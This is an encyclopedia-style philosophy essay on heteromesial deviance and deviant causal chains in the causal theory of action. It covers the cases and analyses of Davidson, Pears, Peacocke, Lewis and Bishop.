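# Heteromesial Deviance and Actions Completed by Another Agent

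## Intentions, actions and deviant causal chains

Heteromesial deviance is a problem in the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them. It arises when what one agent intends comes about only through the deliberate action of another. For example, a patient intends to raise her arm, and a neurophysiologist who can read her intentions from her brain stimulates the nerves that lift it. The patient's intention started the causal chain, and the movement is the one she intended, but it is unclear whether she raised her arm. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1970s, largely because they pose a problem for the most widely held theory of intentional action.

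The causal theory of action addresses a question from Wittgenstein: if one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise my arm, what is left over? Causal theorists answer that a certain kind of cause is left over. They hold that behaviour is an intentional action if and only if suitable mental states cause it in the right way. For Donald Davidson, whose work in the 1960s gave the theory its modern form, these states were a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it. Most later versions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains, centre on intentions, which they do not reduce to desires and beliefs.

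Davidson argued that the reason for which someone acts must be a cause of the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates his argument with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there; he also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either desire, with its belief, would make the trip sensible, yet Larry went for the haircut and not for the soda. According to Davidson, the difference can only be that the desire for a haircut, with its belief, caused the trip and the other pair did not. Some philosophers reject this and explain actions by their goals, without treating the goals as causes. They need another account of what made the haircut Larry's reason, and a few have tried to give one in terms of what he would have done had Gus stopped cutting hair or stopped selling soda.

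The words "in the right way" are there because of a case that Davidson published in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that his grip slackens and the other man falls. Davidson adds that the climber may never have chosen to let go. The climber has a desire and a belief that would rationalise letting go, and they cause his hands to open, but he does not let go intentionally. A deviant causal chain is one that runs from an agent's attitudes to the matching event in such a way that the event is not an intentional action.

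The climber had not yet formed an intention, but the same problem can arise when the agent has one. Magill's *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy* pairs Davidson's case with an example from Harry Frankfurt. A man at a party plans to spill his drink as the signal for a robbery, but his nerves make his hands tremble and the drink spills. Although he planned to spill it, he does not do so intentionally. Replacing Davidson's desire and belief with an intention therefore does not solve the problem. The phrase "in the right way" is still unexplained, and Davidson doubted that anyone could give a full analysis of it.

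Deviance can also occur after the agent has acted. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses by a wide margin, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired the gun intentionally but did not kill his enemy intentionally. The usual explanation is that the death did not happen according to his plan, which did not involve the pigs. This explanation is of little use for the climber or the man at the party. To see why, one needs the notion of a basic action.

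### Basic and non-basic actions

A basic action is one an agent does not perform by doing something else. The standard example is raising an arm. Turning on a light is non-basic, since one does it by pressing a switch, and one presses the switch by moving a finger. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives an example of the difference that involves only the agent's own body. A woman whose left arm is paralysed uses her right arm to push it along a certain path. She controls the right arm directly, but the movement of the left arm is an effect of what she does with the right, much as the lighting of a bulb is an effect of pressing the switch.

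Arthur Danto introduced the term "basic action" in the 1960s and defined it causally: an action is basic when no other action of the same agent causes it. Pears discusses the repairs this definition needed in *The Appropiate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions* (1975). If I put my razor on a high shelf on Monday, I cause myself to reach for it on Tuesday, but the reaching is still basic, so the definition should rule out only causes within the same sequence of action. The "by means of" relation also need not be causal. An audience member who raises his hand signals that he has a question, but the signal is not a further event caused by the raised hand, which counts as a signal by convention.

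In a sense, a person who clenches a fist first sends an impulse down the motor nerve, but nobody counts sending the impulse as the basic action. Pears explains that people have only a general intention to send whatever impulse will clench the fist, just as a buyer at a vending machine intends to set off whatever mechanism will deliver the matches. Their specific intention is to clench the fist.

However, the boundary can shift. Pears imagines a child born with all his motor nerves severed. A therapist wires their ends to dials, names the various impulses, and teaches the child to produce each one when she calls for it. After enough practice, some of it with the dials disconnected, the child would treat sending an impulse as the thing he simply does. If surgeons later joined the nerves, he would at first regard his limbs as tools. What is basic therefore depends partly on what an agent has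 learned to do at will, and anatomy does not determine it in advance.

Pears uses the term "vestibule of agency" for the bodily movement and the causes leading up to it. Deviance outside the vestibule usually shows up as a mismatch with the agent's plan, as with the pigs, but the agent has hardly any plan for what happens inside it. The man at the party had no view about which nerves and muscles should tip the glass, so the ones that did tip it cannot have departed from his plan. This is why deviance in basic action has proved the harder problem, and why the Encyclopedia's current entry on action lists many proposed solutions but no agreed one.

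### Lightning and the severed nerve

An intended movement can come about in an odd way without a deviant causal chain, because sometimes the intention is not a cause of the movement. Two of Pears's cases show the difference between this and deviant causation.

A gunman is about to squeeze the trigger, unaware that an accident during the chase has cut the motor nerve to his index finger. At that moment, lightning flashes nearby and induces a current in the nerve from the cut to the finger, and the finger moves just as he intended. Pears holds that the gunman has not performed an intentional basic action, and this seems right. The movement matches his intention only by coincidence, since the lightning would have moved the finger whatever he had in mind. So even the crudest causal theory, which does not require the intention to cause the movement in the right way, gives the correct verdict.

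The chance flash also counts against replacing the causal condition with the agent's own knowledge. People can usually tell at once whether they moved or something moved them, but the gunman would claim to know this just as immediately, and he would be wrong.

In a variant of the case, the impulse that leaves the gunman's cortex itself attracts the lightning, which then generates a fresh impulse in the nerve beyond the cut. This time the gunman does cause his finger to move. An unbroken causal chain runs from his intention to the movement, and the movement matches the intention, so on the simple causal theory it is his intentional action. Pears thinks there is a strong case against that verdict, though he is more cautious than he was about the chance flash and admits that the matter is "not yet clear" at that point in his argument. If he is right, the attracted flash is a proper case of deviance,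 because the intention causes the movement but does so in the wrong way.

Pears first attributes the problem in the lightning case to unreliability. Brain activity does not regularly bring on lightning, and an intentional action should not succeed by sheer luck. Yet a person whose motor nerves are almost destroyed will seldom manage to clench a fist, and when he does, he clenches it intentionally. So Pears requires only that the sequence belong to a reliable type. He then shows that this requirement is not sufficient, using a case that involves another person. Suppose that a physiologist always observes the impulse in a patient's severed nerve and always reproduces it artificially on the far side of the cut. The sequence is reliable, but Pears denies that the resulting finger movement is the patient's intentional basic action. He would allow that it was if a prosthetic device bridged the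 gap. Such a device would be an "action-aid", comparable to a hearing aid. He says the physiologist's apparatus is not an action-aid because it is not regularly attached to the patient's body and because it works only through the physiologist's own agency.

The appeal to attachment looks like the weaker of these reasons, since the physiologist would still have to work the apparatus even if it were strapped to the patient for life. The other reason is the physiologist's agency, but Pears does not say why a reliable wire may carry the impulse across the gap and a reliable person may not.

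### The heteromesial chain

In *Natural Agency* (1989), John Bishop named chains of this kind "heteromesial", from Greek roots meaning "other" and "middle". *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) quotes his definition, on which a chain is heteromesial when it runs from intention to matching behaviour "through the intentional actions of a second agent". The first agent is the person whose intention starts the chain, and the second agent is the intermediary whose own action lies between that intention and the result.

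A causal chain is heteromesial only if another person's action lies between the agent's intention and its result. A surgeon who repaired my hand last year is part of the causal history of my waving it today, but none of her actions lies between my intention to wave and the wave. Pears's physiologist does act in that interval, and performs a new action each time.

The definition also leaves open whether the chain is deviant. Bishop describes an assistant whose only job is to hold together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The assistant holds them intentionally, so the chain is heteromesial, but most people would say that the patient moves her own arm. Bishop agrees, and reserves the term "preemptively heteromesial" for chains in which the second agent's part takes control away from the first. According to Buckareff, Myles Brand took the stricter view that every chain through a second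 agent undermines the first agent's action. Pears's remarks suggest a similar view, since he requires the agent to operate any prosthetic link "by himself alone", which a patient who depends on an assistant's grip does not do. Here "heteromesial deviance" means only the deviance that arises when the second agent takes control away, and philosophers disagree about which chains have it.

### Did she move, and did she bring it about?

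Cases involving a second agent raise two questions that are easy to confuse. The basic-action question is whether the first agent performs a basic action at all when she has an intention but a second agent produces the bodily movement that fits it. The attribution question arises when the first agent has already performed a basic action, such as speaking or signing, and another agent's basic action then brings about a distant result. The question is then whether that result counts as something the first agent did, as distinct from something she caused or is to blame for.

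In a footnote to *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, Aguilar distinguishes "prosthetic agents" from "interpersonal interactions", a label he takes from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré. A prosthetic agent's intentional action helps to produce what would be another agent's own basic action. In an interpersonal interaction, the causal chain starts with one agent's basic action and ends with another's. Pears's physiologist and Bishop's assistant are prosthetic agents, while a manager who tells a clerk to cancel an order is party to an interpersonal interaction.

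A rough test is to imagine that the second agent refuses. If the neurophysiologist puts down his electrodes, the patient's arm lies still and she has not moved anything. If the clerk ignores the manager, the order stands, but the manager has still acted by giving an instruction. The only doubt is about which results count as part of her action.

The test needs a qualification, because some philosophers, including Jennifer Hornsby, hold that trying to move a limb is itself an action. On their view, the patient has acted even when the neurophysiologist refuses, because she has tried. The two questions remain distinct, since one must still ask whether her trying amounted to raising her arm or was a failed attempt whose intended result someone else brought about. Pears's child presents a more serious complication. Once he can send a named impulse at will, sending it is his basic action, and a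 therapist who reads the dial and moves his arm for him intervenes after that action. The attribution question then arises for the movement of his own arm, though his wiring might be no different from that of a patient who has never learned to send the impulse at will.

The questions should be kept apart because an answer to one does not carry over to another. Brand wrote that "no one can perform someone else's action", a principle that Aguilar sets beside the intuition that the neurophysiologist's patient does not act. If the principle is true, the manager did not press the clerk's keys, but the manager may still have cancelled the order. People commonly describe an action by its effects, which Joel Feinberg called the accordion effect, and the attribution question is whether such a description can include effects that depend on another person's choice. Remedies do not carry over either.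 A cancellation through the clerk happens exactly as the manager planned, so it does not depart from the plan as the stampeding pigs case does. Comparing the outcome with the patient's plan will not settle whether she moved, because she had no plan for her nerves.

When a person's body is wired to a neurophysiologist who connects her intention to her movement, the question is whether she has performed a basic action. When a manager delegates a task, the question is whether what the delegate does can be attributed to the manager. Most software also raises this attribution question, because someone who types a command or asks an AI system to book a flight has finished moving her fingers before the program does its part, whether or not the program counts as an agent. In a brain–computer interface, however, the decoder, which is the program that turns recorded neural activity into a command,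 a movement or text, may come between the intention and the movement, as the neurophysiologist does. One then has to ask whether the user has performed a basic action before asking what else she has done.

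## Peacocke's neurophysiologist and differential explanation

In *Holistic Explanation* (1979), Christopher Peacocke returned to Pears's problem of the reliable physiologist as he tried to explain what it is for an intention to cause a movement in the right way. He proposed a version of the sensitivity condition, which requires that if the content of the intention had differed, the behaviour would have differed to match. This deals well with the nervous climber, but Peacocke recognised that it does not exclude a neurophysiologist who carries out a patient's intentions for her, so he added a separate clause to do so. Philosophers still disagree about whether he was entitled to add it.

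### Differential explanation

Peacocke calls his version of sensitivity "differential explanation". He defines it for any two things x and y with features φ and ψ. On the definition, which Magill quotes, x's being φ differentially explains y's being ψ when two conditions hold:

1. x's being φ is a non-redundant part of the explanation of y's being ψ.
2. The laws used in that explanation specify functions that fix y's being ψ from x's being φ.

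For an action, x is an intention and y is a movement. The feature φ might be that the intention is to raise an arm by 20 degrees, and ψ that the arm rises by 20 degrees. A function is a rule that assigns a size of movement to each size the agent might intend.

When an agent with healthy nerves intends to raise her arm by a certain angle, it rises by that angle. This meets both conditions for differential explanation. The movement is a function of the intended angle, and the intended angle is a non-redundant part of the explanation, since without it one could explain why her arm moved but not why it rose by 20 degrees rather than 10.

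Now suppose that the thought of raising her arm makes her so nervous that her arm jerks upwards, always by 20 degrees. If she intends 20 degrees, her intention causes exactly the movement she intended. A function still relates the intended angle to the movement, since the constant function assigns 20 to every intended angle. But the first condition fails, because intending any other angle would have produced the same jerk. The fact that she intended 20 degrees is therefore redundant in explaining why her arm rose by 20.

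Davidson's climber fails for the same reason. McDonnell argues in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains* that the thought of deliberately harming someone unnerves the climber, and that the details about ropes and grips contribute nothing. If he had been thinking of cutting the rope with a knife, he would presumably have been just as nervous and his hands would still have opened. McDonnell's own remedy requires causes to be proportional to their effects, an idea he takes from Stephen Yablo. If a pigeon pecks at anything red and someone shows it a scarlet triangle, the proportional cause of the peck is the triangle's redness, because the specific shade made no difference. Similarly, the thought of loosening his hold on the rope is too specific to be the proportional cause of the climber's nerves.

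This treatment of the climber relies on nervousness being crude. If the thought of a larger movement always made someone's nerves produce a correspondingly larger jerk, the intended angle would determine the actual one and the definition would admit the case. Perhaps such a person would simply have an odd way of moving her arm. Still, the definition excludes ordinary nervousness because of how ordinary nervousness works, so it would not exclude every process one might call nervousness.

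Unlike Pears, Peacocke does not require the link between intention and movement to be reliable. He imagines a substance that is present in someone's brain only by luck and that stops neural messages from becoming scrambled. Without it, her body would still move, but the movements would not in general match what she intended. Peacocke holds that her movements can be intentional while she has the substance. This seems right, and it means that one cannot object to the neurophysiologist merely because he might not be there tomorrow.

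A more serious difficulty is that the definition requires the movement to be a function of the intention, but not to match it. Magill imagines an agent whose body always does the opposite of what she intends, and points out that her intentions would still differentially explain her behaviour. A numerical variant is worse for Peacocke. Suppose a damaged nerve always produces a movement of 40 degrees minus the intended angle. If the agent intends to raise her arm by 10 degrees, it rises by 30, but if she intends 20, it rises by 20. In that one case she gets what she intended, through a function that the laws specify, although she could hardly be said to control her arm. Peacocke went on to propose a "strong" form of differential explanation, but Magill thinks it does not escape the objection. The obvious repair is to require matching across the whole range of intended angles, as the sensitivity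 condition does, but this would still not resolve the neurophysiologist case.

### The neurophysiologist's part

The patient intends to raise her arm by 20 degrees. A neurophysiologist who understands her brain examines its state and works out what she intends. He decides to bring about exactly that movement, so he stimulates her efferent nerves, which carry signals from the brain to the muscles. The muscles contract and her arm rises by 20 degrees. If she had intended to raise it by 10 or 30 degrees, he would have read that intention and produced the matching movement.

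| Intended angle | Healthy nerve | Nervous jerk | Reversed nerve | Neurophysiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 10° | 20° | 30° | 10° |
| 20° | 20° | 20° | 20° | 20° |
| 30° | 30° | 20° | 10° | 30° |

When the agent intends 20 degrees, her arm rises by 20 degrees in all four cases, so nobody can detect deviance by looking only at what happened. The nervous jerk and the reversed nerve differ from the healthy nerve in what would have happened had she intended something else, but the neurophysiologist does not. A proportionality requirement like McDonnell's would not exclude him either, since he attends to every detail of her intention and each detail makes a difference to what he does.

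Once the explanation includes the neurophysiologist's knowledge of the patient's brain and his aim of giving her whatever movement she intends, the angle she intends fixes the angle by which her arm rises. Someone might object that no law fixes what the neurophysiologist will decide, so Peacocke's second condition fails. This objection would be awkward for a causal theorist, because the causal theory already assumes that people's decisions causally explain what they do.

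Sensitivity also fails to distinguish the neurophysiologist from Bishop's assistant, who merely holds the patient's wires together. The review *Natural Agency, by John Bishop* points out that the movement varies with the intention in both cases. Any difference between them must therefore lie in something other than how the movements match the intentions.

### The clause about another person's intentions

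Peacocke denies that the patient raises her arm. Like Pears, he thinks such cases strain the idea that agents originate their own actions. He therefore adds a clause saying that the route by which an intention produces a movement "should not run through the intentions of another person". This gives the verdict he wants, but it does so by forbidding the feature that causes the trouble.

In *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, Aguilar makes two objections to the clause. The first is that it is arbitrary, because it rules out clearly conceivable cases without explaining what is wrong with them. The second is that it is hard to reconcile with the causal theory's acceptance of transitive causation. Causation is transitive if, whenever one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first also causes the third. Causal theorists rely on this when they trace a movement back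 through muscles and nerves to an intention, and they also accept that one person can cause an effect through another person's action. Aguilar asks why a causal chain that may pass through wires and nerves should be ruled out when it passes through a person.

The complaint about transitivity is weaker than the complaint about arbitrariness. Peacocke can agree that the patient's intention causes her arm to rise and still deny that she raises it intentionally. The climber's desire and belief also cause his hands to open, by making him nervous, and no causal theorist concludes that he let go intentionally. So the clause does not contradict transitivity, but it does need a justification, and the charge of arbitrariness is that it lacks one.

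The best reason available is Peacocke's own, that agents originate their actions, but it needs more explanation. When the patient's arm rises, the neurophysiologist has acted intentionally and for reasons of his own. Buckareff quotes Bishop's remark that it is "wholly up to the neurophysiologist" how the body moves, even if he adopts a general policy of matching the patient's intentions. He chose that policy and could give it up. The table above therefore holds with a healthy nerve because of how the patient's body is built, but with the neurophysiologist because he has decided that it should. In his case, her intention affects her arm only as information that he takes into account.

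This is different from saying that the patient cannot rely on him. A person with the lucky brain substance still acts, even though the substance might vanish at any moment. The substance does not decide anything, and its presence does not make the movement someone else's doing. To support the clause, origination has to mean that no other agent settles whether the intention takes effect, not just that the intention comes first or usually succeeds.

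One can test whether the words "another person" matter by giving the second intention to the patient herself. Suppose she reads her own brain state from a monitor and uses her right hand to work a stimulator that raises her left arm. The chain from her first intention to the movement still runs through a second one, but both are now hers. She does raise her left arm, though only by working the stimulator, so the raising is not a basic action. Her own intervening intention therefore changes how she raises the arm, but if the intervening intention is the neurophysiologist's, it is doubtful that she raises it at all. The clause is right to mention whose intention it is, at least if one shares Peacocke's verdict about the original case.

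Magill defends the clause differently. He concedes that it and differential explanation rest on different ideas, and that this makes the clause look ad hoc. To solve this, he builds the clause into an account of the will, which he describes as a mechanism that responds to an agent's attitudes and moves her body without her being directly aware of its operation. Training and habit shape how it responds. If acting consists in being moved by this mechanism, an agent does not act when someone else's decision replaces the mechanism's working. On Magill's view, the path from the will to the movement must not pass through anyone's intentions, including the agent's own. This fits the verdict that a patient with her own stimulator performs no basic action with her left arm.

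On this account the clause is no longer an isolated stipulation, but accepting it on these terms means also accepting Magill's theory of the will. The account must also address a neuroscientist who manipulates the will itself. Suppose he makes the will respond to a desire that the agent's habits would have led it to ignore. Magill says that the resulting behaviour is cut off from her character, and suggests calling it "quasi-acting", since it is unlike a spasm and might feel to her just like acting. This objection does not apply if the neuroscientist produces only what her will would have produced without him, because her character then makes the same difference to her behaviour as before.

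Magill also argues that Peacocke's clause is narrower than it looks. He says it does not exclude the case of the assistant who holds the broken wires, because the movement depends on her intention to hold them but the causal route passes through the wires rather than through her intention. He adds the case of an intervener who installs a switch on the route and sometimes uses it to block an action. When the intervener leaves the switch alone, Magill sees no reason to deny that the agent acts, just as a prisoner still acts when he does something his restraints allow. These replies save the clause from some bad results, but they rely on a distinction between a causal chain that passes through an intention and one that merely depends on it, and it is not obvious how to apply that distinction to every case.

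### The view that the patient acts after all

One can avoid the need for a clause by rejecting Peacocke's verdict, which Magill calls deciding to "tough it out". If the neurophysiologist always produces the movement that the patient intends, he functions as a prosthetic device, though an unnecessary one if her nerves were healthy. A patient with a severed nerve would act if surgeons fitted an implant that did the same job, so it may seem odd that she could not act if a person did it instead. It is odder still that a healthy patient should not count as raising her arm when, without him, she would have raised it by exactly the same amount.

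Aguilar rejects this view on the ground that strong intuitions count against it. That is a weak reply to someone who lacks or distrusts those intuitions. The view is also theoretically attractive, because it would let causal theorists keep sensitivity as their whole account of basic deviance if they could deal with the reversed nerve.

The main difficulty with this view is that it must treat one movement as the action of two agents. The neurophysiologist intentionally raises the patient's arm by stimulating her nerves. If she also raises it, and does so as a basic action, then he does more than help her, because his decision to act is part of the mechanism by which she does something she is supposed to do directly. This may be acceptable if the operator is so drilled that he no longer considers whether to respond. It is much harder to accept in Peacocke's case, where the neurophysiologist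 decides "on a particular occasion" to produce the movement and could have decided not to.

We may be tempted to say that the patient acts partly because the word "intentional" is ambiguous, an ambiguity Magill finds in another of Peacocke's examples. Freud's servant plans on Monday to break his master's vase on Wednesday, knowing that nerves will make him drop it when he picks it up. He then forgets about the nerves but still intends to break the vase in the ordinary way. On Wednesday his nerves make him drop it. Peacocke says that the release of his grip was intentional relative to Monday's intention but not relative to Wednesday's. Magill replies that the servant did intend on Monday that his grip would loosen, but that loosening it was not an intentional action under any description. We can draw the same distinction for the patient. She intended that her arm would rise, and it rose, but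 this would also be true if she had asked a friend to lift it, so it does not settle whether she raised her arm.

### Seeing with a prosthetic eye

The same problem arises for causal theories of perception, on which a person sees something only if it causes her visual experience in the right way. McDonnell quotes an example from Peacocke's "Deviant Causal Chains" (1979). A man who has taken a hallucinogen stands among redwood trees, and their scent gives him a vivid image of redwoods that happens to match the ones around him. The trees cause a matching experience, but he does not see them. Many other arrangements of redwoods would have given off the same scent and produced the same image, just as many different intentions would have produced the same nervous jerk.

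In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, Lewis (1980) proposes a requirement very close to the sensitivity condition. On his account, a person sees if the scene before her eyes causes matching experience as part of a suitable pattern of counterfactual dependence. There must be a large class of possible scenes, each of which would have caused a closely matching experience, and the class must divide into many groups, with scenes from different groups causing different experiences. The requirement can be met to different degrees, depending on the size of the class, the number of groups and the closeness of the match. Lewis gives the example of a blind man who fails to meet it. A light meter wired to his brain gives him the experience of one particular landscape whenever the light is bright enough, and by chance that landscape is in front of him. He does not see it, since any equally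 bright scene would have given him the same experience.

Lewis considers and rejects requiring the normal causal process instead. If a few people turned out to have visual systems working on quite different principles, nobody would conclude that they were blind. A prosthetic eye made of a camera, a computer and electrodes in the brain would also let a blind person see. Lewis does not require reliability either. A prosthetic eye with a loose wire gives genuine sight whenever the wire touches its contact, even if only once. This agrees with Peacocke's verdict on the lucky brain substance.

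Lewis then discusses a case similar to that of the neurophysiologist. He admits that a prosthetic eye seems less convincing if some of its parts have "wills of their own" and cooperate because they want to. But he thinks that this difference, like the difference between a computer inside the skull and one in a knapsack, merely reflects how closely the device resembles a natural eye. Since he has already denied that seeing requires the natural process, he sees no need to limit how a prosthetic eye may work, and he finds even the least convincing kinds convincing enough. His position on vision therefore matches that of those who say that the neurophysiologist's patient acts.

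Lewis's argument does not transfer directly to action. To see a scene is to receive information about it, and the viewer need not originate anything. She can still tell one scene from another if a helper inside the device chooses to pass the information on accurately. Acting is supposed to be the agent's own doing, so it matters if someone else decides whether the movement takes place. Peacocke could therefore agree with Lewis about prosthetic eyes and keep his clause for action. Still, Lewis's diagnosis should make one a little less confident in the intuition about the patient. People are uneasy about a helper with a will even in the case of sight, where the viewer need not originate an action, so part of their unease about the neurophysiologist may come only from the strangeness of the arrangement.

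Another of Lewis's cases casts doubt on whether sensitivity is even necessary. A person's eyes are working normally, but a censor is ready to make sure that she has one particular experience whatever is in front of her. The scene happens to produce that experience by itself, so the censor does nothing. Lewis concludes that she does not see, because she cannot discriminate between scenes. *Censored Vision* (Le Catt 1982), a reply that Lewis published under a pseudonym, holds that she clearly does see. It proposes a weaker requirement of "stepwise" dependence, drawing partly on a distinction in *Holistic Explanation*. A different scene would have produced different signals at some intermediate stage in her visual system. If those signals had been different at that stage, with the censor already standing idle, her experience would have been different too. Her experience meets this requirement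 even though a change in the scene would not have changed it.

In the corresponding case for action, a neurophysiologist wants the patient's arm to rise by exactly 20 degrees. He will block her nerves and force that movement if she intends anything else, but she intends 20 degrees, so he leaves her alone and her healthy nerves raise her arm. Her arm would rise by 20 degrees whichever of the three intentions she had, as with the nervous jerk. Yet it is hard to deny that she raised her arm, since nobody interfered. Stepwise dependence gives the right answer here, because her arm would have risen by a different amount if a different impulse had left her brain after he had decided to do nothing. But it cannot replace Peacocke's clause, because it also holds when the neurophysiologist does intervene and carries out whatever the patient intends. In that case, his reading depends on her intention,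 his decision depends on his reading, and the movement depends on his decision.

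## Bishop's feedback condition

Bishop agreed with Peacocke that the neurophysiologist's patient does not raise her arm, but he thought that a person can act through a causal chain that includes someone else's action. In *Natural Agency* he therefore tried to explain how a second agent takes control of a movement, whereas Peacocke had simply excluded other people's intentions. His answer concerns feedback, the information about a movement that someone or something uses to correct it while it is under way. Roughly, if feedback goes to anyone's mind, it must go to the mind of the person who intended the movement.

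### The assistant and the neurophysiologist

Bishop's argument starts from the contrast between the neurophysiologist and the assistant who merely holds severed wires together. David-Hillel Ruben's review, *Natural Agency, by John Bishop*, gives the details of the assistant's case. An artificial nerve that replaced a patient's diseased one snaps, and the friendly assistant holds the two ends together until someone can solder them.

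While he holds them, her arm rises by whatever angle she intends, although he may not know the angle. The chain therefore satisfies the sensitivity condition, as the neurophysiologist's does, but here Bishop judges that the patient raises her own arm, with help.

The helper could let go at any moment, and then her arm would stay down whatever she intended. But merely by holding on, he cannot make it rise when she intends nothing, or make it rise by 30 degrees when she intends 20. The neurophysiologist can do both. In a passage that Buckareff quotes, Bishop says that once the patient has formed her intention, it is "entirely up to the second agent" to stimulate her nerves, and that she "exercises no further control". Bishop thinks this would be true even if the second agent had a general policy of matching her intentions.

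The assistant is merely part of the mechanism by which the patient directly controls her arm, whereas the neurophysiologist is part of a system that gives her "at best, only indirect control". In Bishop's terms, both causal chains are heteromesial, but only the neurophysiologist's is preemptive.

Pears had drawn a similar line when he counted a prosthetic bridge in a severed nerve as an action-aid, but not his physiologist. He also allowed for action-aids that replace nothing, such as nervousness that raises a man's adrenalin and so strengthens the normal process of moving. Bishop's assistant fits awkwardly into this scheme. He does exactly what a prosthetic bridge would do, but through his own agency, which was Pears's reason for not counting the physiologist as an action-aid. Bishop in effect lets a person be an action-aid, so he has to specify which people qualify.

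Bishop could not simply say that the neurophysiologist has taken control and the assistant has not. He wanted to show that actions belong to the natural order, and that what an action is can be explained solely in terms of events that cause other events. As Ruben's review explains, he wanted to avoid any irreducible notion of an agent who causes things. An agent exercises control in the sense that matters here, so an analysis that left the word unexplained would assume what it was supposed to explain. Bishop was willing to let the success of the causal theory depend on whether he could distinguish the two cases in terms of events. According to *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, he presented his solution as the "Final Breakthrough".

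### Sustained action and servo-control

The solution starts from the fact that most intentional actions are sustained, meaning that the agent regulates them as they happen by monitoring whether the movement is complete or has reached its goal. On simpler causal theories, an intention only starts the movement, which Buckareff calls a "merely ballistic role". Aguilar traces the emphasis on sustained action back at least to Irving Thalberg, who took the idea from Harry Frankfurt, a critic of the causal theory.

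Regulation of this sort requires a servo-system, which compares its output with a target and uses the difference to make corrections. Suppose a healthy person intends to raise her arm by 20 degrees. When the arm has risen 12 degrees, her sensory nerves signal its position, and her muscles keep contracting because 8 degrees remain. If someone hangs a bag on her wrist, the arm lags, her nerves signal the lag, and she pulls harder. The contraction levels off when the arm has risen 20 degrees. The servo-system compares the signals from her arm with the target set by her intention.

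The neurophysiologist can run a similar system. He reads the patient's intention, begins stimulating her nerves and watches her arm on a monitor. He continues when the arm is at 12 degrees, and increases the current if a bag slows it. The result will match her intention just as closely as before. Bishop grants that "there is a servo-system functioning to match the agent's intention all right", but denies that the patient is regulating her movement, because information about her muscles and arm position does not return to her central processing system. If it goes to anyone, it goes to the neurophysiologist, who makes the corrections.

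When the assistant holds the wires, by contrast, the information still reaches the patient's brain in the usual way, so she can tell that the arm is lagging and correct it. This explains why the assistant's power to let go need not worry Bishop. The assistant could end the movement, but he takes no part in guiding it. The explanation also suits Bishop's larger purpose, since one can trace where a signal goes without first deciding who is acting.

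### The analysis clause by clause

Bishop puts these ideas together in an analysis of basic intentional action, which Aguilar quotes in full. It has two numbered conditions, but the second contains several requirements, and it is easier to follow if one separates them. An agent M performs the basic intentional action of doing *a* if and only if:

1. M has a basic intention to do *a*.
2. M's having this intention causes M to produce behaviour of the type intrinsic to doing *a*.
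3. The causal mechanism that leads from the intention to the behaviour satisfies the sensitivity condition.
4. If this mechanism involves feedback, the signal returns to M's central mental processes "if to anyone's".

The first clause refers to an intention, so Bishop must be able to say what an intention is without relying on the notion of action. If intending were itself a mental act, the analysis would explain one action by means of another. Bishop argues that intending is not an act. Ruben's review treats this as an open question, because beliefs and desires can plainly arise in someone who does nothing, but whether intentions can too depends on what they are.

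In the second clause, the behaviour intrinsic to raising an arm is the arm's rising, not the lighting of a bulb whose switch the hand then presses. "Produce" must mean only that the intention causes the behaviour to occur in M's body, because any stronger sense would again assume that M acts. The third clause excludes the nervous climber and the nervous jerk.

The fourth clause, the feedback condition, is new. It contains two "if"s, and both are needed. The first allows for movements that involve no feedback, such as a flick of the finger that is over before any report of it could make a difference. The second allows for automatic corrections in which the signal never reaches a mind at all. The clause therefore excludes less than one might expect:

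| Where the guiding information goes | Example | Does it meet the clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | A flick of the finger | Yes |
| To a mechanism, but to nobody's mind | A self-adjusting device in the nerve | Yes |
| To the patient only | The assistant who holds the wires | Yes |
| To the patient and the second agent | An assistant who also watches the arm | Yes |
| To the second agent only | The neurophysiologist at his monitor | No |

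The table refers to guiding information because, without that restriction, the condition might not exclude even Peacocke's original case. Unless the neurophysiologist also blocks the patient's sensory nerves, she will feel her arm rise. Her brain then receives information about the movement, but the neurophysiologist is the one who uses such information to guide the movement. Bishop must mean that the feedback that guides the movement has to return to the patient.

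### The helper who adjusts his grip

Ruben objects that the condition excludes some cases in which the patient does act. He changes the helper's task so that simply holding on is no longer enough. How the helper must hold the nerve ends now varies with how the patient moves or what happens inside her, so he watches her and adjusts his grip as she moves. He therefore receives the same kind of information as Bishop's neurophysiologist, perhaps just by looking. Ruben thinks that if the patient acted when the helper's grip was steady, she still acts when he has to adjust it.

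He supports this by imagining that the solderers had arrived and joined the nerve ends with a device that had its own feedback mechanism. Nobody would say that the patient could no longer raise her arm just because her repaired nerve adjusted itself. The watchful helper is only an external version of that device. Bishop's analysis can still treat the two differently, because only the helper has a mind for the signal to reach.

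Ruben says that the feedback goes to the helper "as well as to (or instead of)" the patient, but the objection succeeds only if it goes to the helper alone. If the patient can also feel or see her arm and correct its movement, the signal returns to her central mental processes, and Bishop's wording does not exclude the case. The objection therefore requires that her sensory nerves are severed too and her eyes are shut. She intends to raise her arm, the impulse passes through the wires, and the helper tightens his grip whenever the movement loosens the connection. Only he receives information about the arm, so on Bishop's analysis she does not perform a basic action. This seems wrong, because the helper merely keeps the connection sound, and how far the arm rises still depends on the impulse from her brain.

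Bishop could reply that this helper's feedback is the wrong sort. Suppose the wires always begin to slip when the arm passes 10 degrees, and the helper always tightens his grip at that point. He does the same thing whether she intends 20 degrees or 30, and he need not know which. The neurophysiologist, by contrast, has to compare the arm's position with the intended angle to know when to stop. One could therefore restrict the fourth clause to feedback that someone compares with the content of the intention. Ruben's helper would then satisfy the clause, but the neurophysiologist would not.

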